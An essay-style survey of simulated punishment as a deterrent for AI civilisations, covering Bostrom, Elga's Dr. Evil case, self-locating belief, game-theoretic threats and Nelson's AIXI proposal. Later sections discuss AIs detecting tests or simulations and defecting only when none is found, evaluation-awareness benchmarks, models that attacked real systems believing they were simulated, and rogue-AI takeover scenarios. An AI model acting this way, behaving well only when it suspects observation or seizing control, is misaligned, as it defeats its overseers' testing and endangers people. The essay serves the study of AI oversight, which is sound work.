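# Simulated punishment as a deterrent in a future civilisation of AIs

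## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Simulated punishment is harm or loss that an agent suffers inside a computer simulation because of what it did there. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed it as a possible deterrent. An agent that cannot tell whether its world is simulated may behave well in case someone is running that world, watching the agent, and prepared to punish it. The idea draws on the simulation argument in philosophy and on the theory of threats in economics and the study of war.

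The proposal is that a whole civilisation of AIs might stay cooperative because its members can't tell whether they are in a simulation whose operator may punish them for harming others. Suppose that a future economy consists largely of advanced AIs, each holding a share of a common stock of energy and computing power. One of them finds a way to seize its neighbours' shares. No police force can stop it, and the neighbours are too weak to retaliate. But someone might simulate this sort of situation to see what an AI does. The AI therefore weighs the possibility that the world is real and it gains from the theft against the possibility that the world is a test and whoever runs it may strip the AI of everything it has, or do something worse to it. If the penalty looks large enough, the AI leaves its neighbours alone.

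*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) formally analyses a small version of the set-up in what it calls "simulation problems". A simulator tests an agent, perhaps many times, under conditions that the agent cannot distinguish from reality, and the agent is deployed only if it acts as intended in every test. Repetition makes the screening severe, since an agent that misbehaves one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests and about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing fifty. The penalty is mild, because by default a failed agent scores zero. The paper also describes a loophole in which an agent facing two kinds of test may behave perfectly in one kind because it hopes to misbehave in the other once deployed.

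### Bostrom's passage on reward and punishment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Most of the paper is about probability, but near the end Bostrom considers what would follow if simulated civilisations could build their own simulations. Reality might then have many levels, with base reality at the bottom and each simulated world running on a computer in the world below it. Bostrom compares the simulators to gods, because they made the world above them, can watch everything in it and can override its physical laws. But any simulators outside base reality are themselves subject to the simulators below them.

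Bostrom argues that if nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". This includes the people who do live in base reality, so even they may have a reason to behave ethically, although nobody is watching them. Their reason adds to everyone else's, in what Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle". The result would be a moral rule that serves everybody's self-interest even though no one in base reality enforces it.

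The last step, that good conduct in base reality strengthens everyone else's reason to behave well, needs more support than the passage gives it. Presumably, a civilisation with a motive to act morally is more likely to judge its own simulated people by moral standards, so they are more likely to benefit from behaving well. But a civilisation that took ethics seriously might also decide to punish nobody, which would weaken the motive for good conduct that the argument depends on.

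Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) suggests that simulators could step in before a simulated civilisation used too much computing power, so that most civilisations would be simulated and would never run genuine simulations themselves. If that is right, an AI civilisation that has run enormous computations for a long time without interference has some evidence that it lives in base reality. That evidence would also weaken the deterrent for the kind of civilisation it has to restrain.

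In his 2003 paper, Bostrom introduces the passage as "further rumination" rather than a finding, and later calls the practical implications of living in a simulation "not all that radical". In the FAQ, he describes the religious parallels as speculation. He says only that simulators might conceivably reward good behaviour, and that this is slightly more credible if they descend from humans who recognised familiar moral norms. He also allows that such considerations may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

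Belief in a simulation can also encourage different kinds of conduct, because what an agent ought to do depends on what it thinks the simulators want. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), written in response to an early draft of Bostrom's paper, remarked that if our descendants like to "play a moral God" with their simulations, people in them would do well to live praiseworthy lives. Much of his other advice is different. Because a simulation may be short and many of the people in it may be crude fakes, its inhabitants have reason to live for today and care less about others. They should also try to be entertaining, in case bored simulators switch them off.

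Later writers applied the idea to AI. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that simulation arguments might induce a hostile AI to spare humanity, according to the history in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considered a wider group of enforcers that includes simulators, distant civilisations and possibly deities. Together these might uphold "cosmic norms", which a superintelligence would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect. One reply, *what can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that this rests on poorly grounded assumptions about the motives of superintelligent AIs and aliens, and about whether their thinking would converge.

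### The simulation argument

The doubt carries more weight if simulated minds are common, and Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a reason to think they might be. Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would be conscious. He estimates that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Let *P* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to the "posthuman" stage, when they can build such computers, *I* the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and *N* the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is then *PIN* / (*PIN* + 1). If *P* and *I* are both one in a thousand and *N* is a billion, the share is about 99.9 per cent. Since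 *N* could be far larger, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation reaches the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do runs many such simulations, or almost everyone like us is simulated. Bostrom adds that someone who knows that a fraction *x* of people like them are simulated, and has no evidence about which group they belong to, should believe with probability *x* that they are simulated. The argument does not establish which of the three alternatives holds, and Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without a figure.

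The argument is about people with human histories. The FAQ says the method is less secure for minds that are very different from one another, so an AI cannot simply apply the result to itself. It would have to estimate how often someone simulates AIs in its position. That might make the doubt easier to take seriously, since developers have an obvious motive to test an AI before trusting it.

### Three things called simulated enforcers

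An enforcer is whoever detects a breach of a rule and imposes the penalty. The target is the agent whose behaviour the threat is meant to change. "Simulated enforcer" can mean any of three arrangements, and arguments about one often fail for another.

In Bostrom's passage, the enforcer runs a simulation that contains the target and has complete control over the target's world. The threat works because the target is unsure whether it is in a simulation.

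An enforcer may instead affect its target only through the target's predictions. An AI that is thinking of robbing a neighbour predicts how the neighbour would retaliate and decides against it. Here the would-be thief does the simulating, and it may have no doubt that its world is real. Software agents could in principle be very good at this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that they might read one another's code or run it on trial inputs, although both methods remain largely theoretical. *acausal normalcy* argues that agents can more efficiently write proofs about each other, because simulating an agent that is simulating you could go on for ever.

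A prediction becomes a simulation when it is detailed enough. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize behind. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) observes that if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating your thoughts, you cannot know while deliberating whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. A neighbour that modelled the thief this closely would have put a copy of the thief in the position Bostrom describes.

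Finally, the enforcer may itself be software that shares a world with its target. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to protect property rights and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Forethought argues that punishment after the fact would be inadequate, because nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response. The nightwatchman would therefore keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony and stop violations before they happened. Forethought admits that a bad code could become permanent, that one bug could disable every colony's protection at once, and that the surveillance would be extensive. The nightwatchman would be a police force, and it would work even on a target that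 was certain it lived in base reality.

### Cooperation, threats and commitment

Game theory can help analyse whether any of these enforcers could keep the peace. The basic problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual betrayal. For example, suppose two AIs can each respect or raid the other's share. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

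A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In a single round of this game the only one is for both AIs to raid. (When the same players meet again and again, many more outcomes become stable, as the folk theorem shows.)

Now suppose each AI expects a penalty for raiding, already discounted for the chance that it never arrives. If the expected penalty is below 1, nothing changes. If it is above 2, restraint is best whatever the neighbour does, and the dilemma disappears. Between 1 and 2, an AI does best to raid a peaceful neighbour and to give way to a raider, so the stable outcomes have one AI robbing the other. The same can happen when AIs differ in their beliefs, because an AI that dismisses the idea of simulators will raid, and a neighbour that fears them will do best to submit. A deterrent that worked on most of a civilisation could therefore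 leave the believers exposed to raids by the sceptics.

The expected penalty depends partly on whether the threat is credible, meaning that the target has good reason to believe the enforcer will carry it out if defied. A neighbour that would have to use up its own reserves to retaliate may not be believed. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) argues that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the enforcer at least as much as the target, contrary to the common view. He lists three ways of gaining credibility: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

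Commitment means binding oneself in advance to a course that may later be unattractive, and one way to do this is to reduce one's own freedom of action. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one removes the steering wheel. According to the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, such a move works only if it is irreversible and the other side can observe it. A hidden simulator cannot show the target its commitment without revealing that the world is simulated, so the target has to guess at it.

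Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains, as in "Raid my share and I will destroy yours." Extortion threatens harm to extract a concession that the target did not owe, as in "Hand over your share or I will destroy it." A simulator powerful enough to make one kind of threat can also make the other.

### What the proposal needs

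Habdank (2026) presents a current version of the proposal in *A testable framework for AI alignment* and expresses the deterrent as an inequality. Habdank would teach an AI a worldview in which the universe is a simulation run to train human minds, so that harming humanity might lead the simulator to intervene or to end the run, and the AI with it. Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to this worldview, *q* the probability that a harmful plan triggers such a response, *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *G* the expected gain from the plan. The plan is irrational whenever *pqL* > *G*. Habdank describes the simulator's response as correction rather than retribution, and relies on deterrence only as a backstop, but the same inequality applies to punishment. In the raiding game, the most an AI can gain by breaking the peace is 2. If it puts *p* at one in ten and *q* at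 one in two, the threatened loss has to exceed 40 to deter it.

Each term on the left stands for something that has to be true of the target. The target must doubt that it lives in base reality, and it must suspect that a simulator would punish this particular act, because *p* is the chance of such a simulator. The possibility of a simulation run by historians who never interfere does not raise *p*. Habdank accepts that the story does not deter an AI that doesn't believe it. A well-known puzzle about a villain named Dr. Evil concerns whether this sort of doubt should influence a rational agent at all.

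The target must also care about what happens in the simulation. An AI that wants only to build as many factories as possible in base reality loses nothing it values when a simulator deletes its simulated factories. The same difficulty arises in the version of Newcomb's problem described above, where the simulated chooser will be terminated whatever it decides and so has no prize of its own at stake. *When to take one box, when to take two* therefore assumes that the simulated chooser wants to help its real counterpart.

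The target must also expect the threat to be carried out. Once the theft has happened, punishing the thief uses computing power and doesn't undo the theft. A simulator that only wanted to see what the AI would do will have found out by then, and may stop the simulation. Other simulators may have reasons not to intervene. Bostrom's paper on the cosmic host mentions simulations whose purpose requires non-interference.

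The last condition is that there must be a rule worth enforcing, and the target must be able to work out what it is. The inequality omits this condition, so a large enough *pqL* will deter an AI from breaking a bad rule as effectively as a good one. An AI that was certain of being watched, but didn't know by whom, could not tell whether the watcher valued honesty or entertainment. Habdank answers that no one inside the simulation can know how much harm the simulator tolerates, so the cautious course is to do none. That helps only if the AI already accepts that the simulator objects to harming humans.

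Such a deterrent could be wrong even if it worked. If detailed simulations are conscious, as the simulation argument assumes, the punishment falls on someone who can suffer. Bostrom mentions in his 2003 paper that advanced civilisations might prohibit simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering inflicted on the people inside. The enforcer would not have to punish anyone if every target obeyed, but a target can reasonably suspect that it is simulated only if such simulations are fairly common, and some simulated targets may disobey. The enforcer must then either punish a mind that may be able to suffer or let the threat become a bluff.

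## How doubt about being simulated can make an agent comply

The best-known example of this sort of doubt comes from *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force cannot reach him, so it sends him a letter. The Force writes that it has just created a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both of them are now reading the letter. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages, and he must decide whether to surrender.

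Dr. Evil might reason that he can't be sure whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because both are in exactly the same state of mind. If he is Dup and holds out, the Force will torture him. His plans aren't worth that risk, so he should surrender.

Dr. Evil might instead have made up his mind before the letter arrived. He could reason that he is certainly Dr. Evil, that his station is impregnable, and that he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates. If the Force makes a duplicate, it will be just as certain that it is Dr. Evil, but it will have the bad luck to be wrong. Elga rejects this reasoning and concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

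Dup has a body, but a simulated copy would serve the Force equally well, because the threat only requires the copy to have the same experiences as the original. Philosophers call Dr. Evil's problem self-locating uncertainty: not knowing which of several indistinguishable individuals one is. He could know every fact about the moon, the laboratory and both men reading the letter, and still not know which man he was.

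### The indifference principle

Dr. Evil can't rule out being Dup by recalling his youth as an evil mastermind, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares his situation to that of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he would remember none at two either, so he can't tell from memory which time it is.

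This shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. How unsure depends on what Elga calls the indifference principle. A centred world is a complete description of a possible world with one individual at one time marked as "you, now". Two centred worlds are similar if they describe the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. Under the principle, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. Dr. Evil should therefore have a credence of one half that he is Dup.

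The restriction to a single possible world matters a great deal for a simulated deterrent. Someone who imagines being a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, need not take the idea seriously, because they have reason to believe they live in a different world. Elga contrasts this with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell, in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that their program is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that some of the brains have experiences just like his own, he already believes that the deluded minds exist, and under the principle he can't simply assume that he isn't one of them.

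An AI is in the maintenance man's position if it knows that someone is running copies of it. If it has only thought of the possibility, it must first estimate how likely the copies are to exist, and the indifference principle doesn't help with that estimate.

### The coin and the coma

Elga also tries to prove the principle. In his example, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga argues that Al should think he is equally likely to be either one. To show this, he adds a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate whatever the result. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate.

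The proof rests on three claims about what Al should believe at that point:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, since he knew the odds beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he were told that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because the coin had no influence on the duplication.
3. If he were told "either the coin landed heads and you are Al, or it landed tails and you are the duplicate", his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

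"Heads and Al" is one-ninth as likely as "tails and Al", by the second claim, and one-ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate", by the third. So the two tails possibilities are equally likely. They add up to 90 per cent, by the first claim, so each has a probability of 45 per cent. "Heads and Al" has one-ninth of that, which is 5 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45 plus 5, or 50 per cent.

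The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another story, in which the researchers let only one man wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes he has been told. Elga argues that Al went to sleep with a credence of 10 per cent in heads, has neither gained nor lost information about the toss, and so should wake with the same credence. If he instead trusted his memory of being Al, he would announce with relief that he was the one they woke. But the duplicate would announce the same thing, and the duplicate wakes nine times out of ten.

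### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an AI gives a credence of *q* to being in a simulation whose operator will punish it if it defects, for example by seizing its neighbours' energy. Let *L* be what it loses if punished and *G* what it gains by defecting in base reality, both measured against what it would have if it complied. Defecting then brings an expected gain of (1 − *q*)*G* and an expected loss of *qL*, so the AI does better to comply whenever

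*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

This resembles Habdank's inequality, but *q* combines the chance that the AI is in a simulation with the chance that the simulator responds, which Habdank kept separate, and the gain counts only if the AI escapes punishment. The second difference has little effect when *q* is small. In the raiding game, where *G* is at most 2, it lowers the required loss only from 40 to 38 at the odds used earlier.

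For Dr. Evil, *q* = 0.5, so the condition is that *L* exceeds *G*. He should surrender if the torture would be worse for him than destroying the Earth would be good. At *q* = 0.001, *L* must exceed 999 times *G*. An AI would reach this value of *q* if it thought there was a one in 500 chance that anyone had made a punishable copy of it, and then divided that chance equally between being the original and being the copy. In the raiding game, this drop in *q* from 0.5 to 0.001 would raise the threatened loss required from just over 2 to just over 1,998.

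An enforcer can deter an AI with a smaller penalty by making more copies. If the AI is certain that there are *N* copies, the indifference principle gives it a credence of *N*/(*N* + 1) that it is one of them, and *L* need only exceed *G*/*N*. With 999 copies, a penalty slightly larger than a thousandth of the gain is enough. But if the AI doubts that the enforcer exists, and thinks there is only one chance in 500 that there are any copies, then even a billion of them cannot raise *q* above one in 500, and *L* must still exceed 499 times *G*. Some rules for self-locating belief treat the number of copies as evidence that they exist, which would raise *q* further, but the indifference principle alone does not. The enforcer therefore gains more from convincing its target that the copies are real than from making many of them. The Philosophy Defense Force had a reputation for never lying, but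 it is hard to see how a hidden simulator would acquire one.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to putting an exact number on *q*. He uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A bet on roulette is risky, because the gambler doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody is in a position to give it a precise probability. Weatherson argues that treating something as a risk takes knowledge, which Dr. Evil lacks about who he is, and that the indifference principle wrongly produces a precise probability out of ignorance.

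Weatherson would represent such a state of mind by a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil can treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1, so the symmetry of the situation doesn't require him to assign each a probability of one half.

The coma story doesn't persuade Weatherson either, because a risk can turn into an uncertainty. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, then hears that he won his bet. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won the race, so her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the horse. Al likewise learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says that even if Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, it doesn't follow that he has a reason to keep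 it at 10 per cent.

A deterrent can survive this objection if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the AI's range for *q* runs from 0.2 to 0.8. For compliance to be the better option, *L* has to exceed 4*G* if *q* is 0.2, but only *G*/4 if *q* is 0.8. A penalty above 4*G* therefore makes compliance better at every probability in the range. If the penalty is between *G*/4 and 4*G*, the AI's choice depends on its attitude to uncertainty. An AI that judges each option by its worst expected result will use 0.8 and comply, while one that defects unless compliance is better across the whole range will use 0.2 and defect. If the range runs from 0 to 1, no finite penalty leads both AIs to the same choice, because the first complies under any threat and the second never does.

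Weatherson also objects to the indifference principle in cases where the number of copies is left to chance. Dr. Evil, now the one making the threats, rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he makes two duplicates of Odysseus, tells them the same story and rolls again. On a six he tortures both duplicates, and on any other number he makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each Odysseus seems to have a one-in-six chance of torture, because that is the chance of a six on the next roll. But whenever the process stops, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses there have been: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven. The indifference principle therefore seems to put the chance above one half. Weatherson shows that a believer in the principle can escape the contradiction only by giving up a widely accepted rule about combining infinitely many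 probabilities. An enforcer that wanted its threats to have a definite weight could avoid the problem by fixing the number of copies in advance.

### Whether the argument is circular

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2022), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue that the proof assumes its conclusion. In their view, Al does learn something relevant when he wakes in the coma story. He went to sleep certain that he was Al. He wakes unsure of this, but knowing that the coin landed heads if he is Al and tails if he isn't. So his beliefs about who he is should affect his beliefs about the coin.

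Suppose that, before taking account of who was allowed to wake, Al gives a credence of *a* to being Al. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, his credence in heads should then be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This comes to 10 per cent if *a* is one half, as the third claim requires, and 50 per cent if *a* is 0.9. Azhar and colleagues show that the result is 10 per cent only when *a* is exactly one half, so someone who accepts the third claim has already accepted indifference. Al can start from any other value without contradicting himself. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations (2024)* makes the same general point, that the laws of probability do not imply indifference and any defence of it must rely on assumptions about what is plausible. Elga replied, in an email exchange that Azhar and colleagues summarise,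 that one can accept the third claim as an undefended premise if it seems right on its own terms. It seems right to him but not to them, and both sides agree that the argument can go no further.

This damages the deterrent less than it might seem to. Azhar and colleagues think equal credence is a very reasonable default for someone with no evidence either way, and they agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears the torture more than he enjoys his plans. But the enforcer can no longer call a target that ignores the threat irrational. An AI that starts out 90 per cent sure of being the original has a *q* of 0.1 and complies only if *L* exceeds 9*G*. One that starts out completely sure will never comply. An AI that can choose its own starting beliefs and foresees such threats therefore has a motive to make itself certain that it is the original before one arrives.

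Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location* and argues that no way of dividing one's credence among indistinguishable copies is more rational than any other. When someone wakes up wondering what time it is, a physical process has determined the answer, and a good estimate reflects how that process works. But no process put a particular person into Dr. Evil's body rather than Dup's. There are two men with the same thoughts, and no further physical fact about which of them is "me".

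Betting can't settle which credence is right either, because the best bet depends on whose winnings count. Adlam adapts an example in which scientists make five copies of a sleeping person, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year. On waking, each copy bets on its own number before it can see how heavy it is. If the aim is to win as much as possible in total, they should all bet on 1, since two of them have it. If they care about the copies in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, such credences are just measures of how much someone cares about each copy, and rationality doesn't determine what anyone should care about.

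If Adlam's view is right, *q* measures how much the AI cares about its copies, and a Dr. Evil who doesn't care what happens to Dup makes no mistake when he launches the bomb. Extra copies would not help the Force, because he would give them no weight either. An AI that cares only about base reality is the extreme case. The deterrent would still work on an AI that cared equally about every mind indistinguishable from its own. Adlam's view is hard to reconcile with how the letter would feel to its reader, who may be about to be tortured himself. But his fear doesn't show that *q* should be one half rather than one tenth.

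### The brain race

Elga admits he is uneasy about his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could use the same trick in his defence. Before the Force wrote to him, he could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, with experiences matching his, and arranged for a machine to torture any that surrendered. When the letter came, he would have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains and ought not to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains to be tortured for holding out, and Dr. Evil could respond by making millions to be tortured for surrendering. Elga calls this a "brain race", a term he credits to Stephanie Lewis, and dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on one.

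Dr. Evil can't rule out being one of the brains by remembering that he set them up, because each brain has that memory too. Elga argues that someone with the memory can trust it as a record of what Dr. Evil did without trusting that he is Dr. Evil.

Suppose the enforcer has *m* copies that it will punish for defying it and the target has *n* copies that it will punish for surrendering. Each punishment costs a copy *L*, and the original gains *G* from defiance. With equal credence in being any of the *m* + *n* + 1 individuals, the target should surrender when *mL* exceeds *nL* + *G*, or

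(*m* − *n*)*L* > *G*.

The table shows such a race with *L* = 10 and *G* = 4. The middle columns give the expected result of each choice for someone who doesn't know which individual they are.

| Enforcer's copies | Target's copies | If it defies | If it surrenders | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.00 | 0 | Surrender |
| 1 | 300 | −0.02 | −9.93 | Defy |
| 5,000 | 300 | −9.43 | −0.57 | Surrender |
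| 5,000 | 2,000,000 | −0.02 | −9.98 | Defy |

The side with more copies wins, apart from a small advantage that *G* gives the target. By the end, what happens to the Earth hardly affects the calculation, because the original is one individual among two million. Either side could also make its punishments more severe instead of more numerous, since only the total punishment on each side matters.

The race therefore depends on computing power, and for the target, only its power in base reality counts. The enforcer can delete a simulated AI's defensive copies because they run on the enforcer's hardware, but it can't reach copies that the original runs on its own machines. An AI that already controls more computing power than all its neighbours combined could win the race against them, and it is also the AI they most need to deter. But it would have to set up its defence before the threat arrived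 and be willing to torment copies of itself. The enforcer's best chance of success may be that its targets are unprepared or unwilling to do this.

### Whether an AI could tell that it was simulated

The threat fails if the copy can tell that it is a copy, because the original, finding no sign of a simulation, would then know that it was safe. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes a scheme for cooperation that needs AIs that can't tell whether they are simulated. It considers whether telling is impossible in principle or merely difficult in practice.

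Kovarik and colleagues see no way for an AI to infer from its own consciousness that it isn't simulated. They take no position on whether humans can do so by arguing that a computer can't simulate consciousness. An AI already runs on a computer, and nothing important about it changes when it runs inside a simulation on the same computer. It learns about its surroundings only through a stream of bits, which an operator can in principle make identical in both cases. Even if some future conscious AI could always tell the difference, many simpler ones could not, and developers already test simple agents that can't distinguish a test from real use. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the useful question is which agents an operator can fool, and whether any of them is also capable enough for the task.

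An agent is easier to fool with a simulation when it sees little of the world. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity, but only if the other gives too. They authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the programs many times and acts only on the final output. Unless her computer has a security flaw, neither program can tell which run is real, because each receives only numbers. If the programs had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty of simulation to rise sharply as the agent interacts more with the world and tries harder to find out whether it is in a simulation. A sufficiently capable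 agent might always be able to devise a randomly chosen experiment that would expose the simulation.

An AI deciding whether to take its neighbours' energy is much closer to the bank case. It may have telescopes, factories and centuries of records, and the neighbours it would rob are advanced AIs that the operator would also have to imitate. It also has a strong reason to look for flaws, because it can test first and defect only if it finds none.

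Even imperfect tests weaken the deterrent considerably. Suppose a test exposes a simulation with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. An AI that finds nothing should multiply the odds that it is simulated by 1 − *d*, so the penalty needed to deter it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). If *q* starts at 0.5 and a test with *d* = 0.9 finds nothing, *q* falls to about 0.09 and *L* must exceed 10*G*. If *d* = 0.99, *L* must exceed 100*G*. The enforcer can compensate by making ten or a hundred times as many copies of the AI if the AI cares equally about all its copies and is certain that they exist, but otherwise it has to build better simulations.

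Today's language models can already recognise many of the tests that developers give them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 similarly found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Most of these tests are much cruder than a simulation designed to deceive, and *EvalDetectBench* asked the models outright instead of waiting for them to become suspicious. Still, the results show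 that the enforcer's simulations would have to keep improving as its targets did.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded it was a complete replica. Anthropic judged that the model's reading of the evidence was biased towards carrying on with the task.

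The model kept attacking while it mistook its surroundings for a simulation and stopped as soon as it realised they were real, although Anthropic found that it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. A deterrent relies on the opposite response, in which an AI in base reality that thinks it is simulated fears the simulator. Li and colleagues mention the same danger, that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the compliance condition, such an AI has a *q* of zero, however sure it is that it is being simulated.

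## Deterring a powerful AI with promises about future simulations

The Philosophy Defense Force has already made its duplicate when it writes to Dr. Evil. People who fear losing control of a future AI can't do the same, because the AI they want to copy doesn't exist yet. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested they could promise to make the copy later, in a future where things had gone well.

Nelson posted the idea to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined one future in which people build a "friendly" AI that helps them, and another in which they accidentally release a "rogue" AI that nobody can stop and that will destroy humanity in pursuit of some goal of its own. Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it thought it was about to destroy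 humanity. The friendly AI would switch the copy off if it went ahead, but let it go on pursuing its goal if it relented. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet could not be sure that it wasn't the copy.

People would carry out the threat only in a future without a real rogue AI, but they need its protection in a future with one, where they couldn't carry it out. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, points out that the rogue AI may doubt the promise because it doesn't believe that Nelson would have any influence over a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that anyone would have built a friendly AI at all.

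### Alice, Bob and the coin

Nelson worked through an example on his blog, where he also posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that year. The rogue AI in the example is a version of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, and its only goal is to collect rewards. To predict the world, it searches for computer programs that would produce its observations and assigns higher probability to shorter ones.

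Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One is a super-genius who will succeed and the other will build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can tell which is which until it is too late. If people just pick one, they have an even chance of disaster. Nelson asks how they could do better.

Left to itself, AIXI would trick people into building an army of robots to hold down its reward button for ever, then jail or kill anyone who might interfere. Nelson sets the value of this outcome to AIXI at 1. AIXI could also take over and build the robots but leave people reasonably free wherever this posed no substantial risk to it. Nelson calls this outcome "grudgingly friendly" and sets its value at 0.999.

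Suppose Alice is the super-genius. She announces that if she builds her AI, it will also build AIXI and feed it the same observations it would have had if Bob had been the builder. Her AI will shut AIXI off unless AIXI chooses the grudgingly friendly outcome. Alice and Bob then toss a coin, and the winner builds an AI. AIXI exists either way, in base reality if Bob wins and in a simulation if Alice wins. Since it receives the same inputs in both cases, it makes the same choice.

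Grudging friendliness is worth 0.999 to AIXI whoever won. Full takeover is worth 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won. If AIXI's credence that Alice won is *q*, takeover has an expected value of 1 − *q*, so AIXI should spare people whenever *q* is above 0.001. This is the compliance condition from the Dr. Evil case, with *G* = 0.001 and *L* = 0.999. The threshold is low because AIXI gives up very little by sparing people.

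Although the coin is fair, *q* need not be one half, because AIXI judges the two possibilities by the length of the programs that describe them. Both programs contain the same laws of physics and the same history up to the toss, and differ mainly in how they locate AIXI in the world. If Bob won, the program might locate it as the first powerful AI built, and if Alice won, as the second. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the simulation program can be almost ten bits longer before *q* drops below 0.001. If it is five bits longer, *q* is about 3 per cent and AIXI complies, but if it is twenty bits longer, *q* is about one in a million and AIXI takes over.

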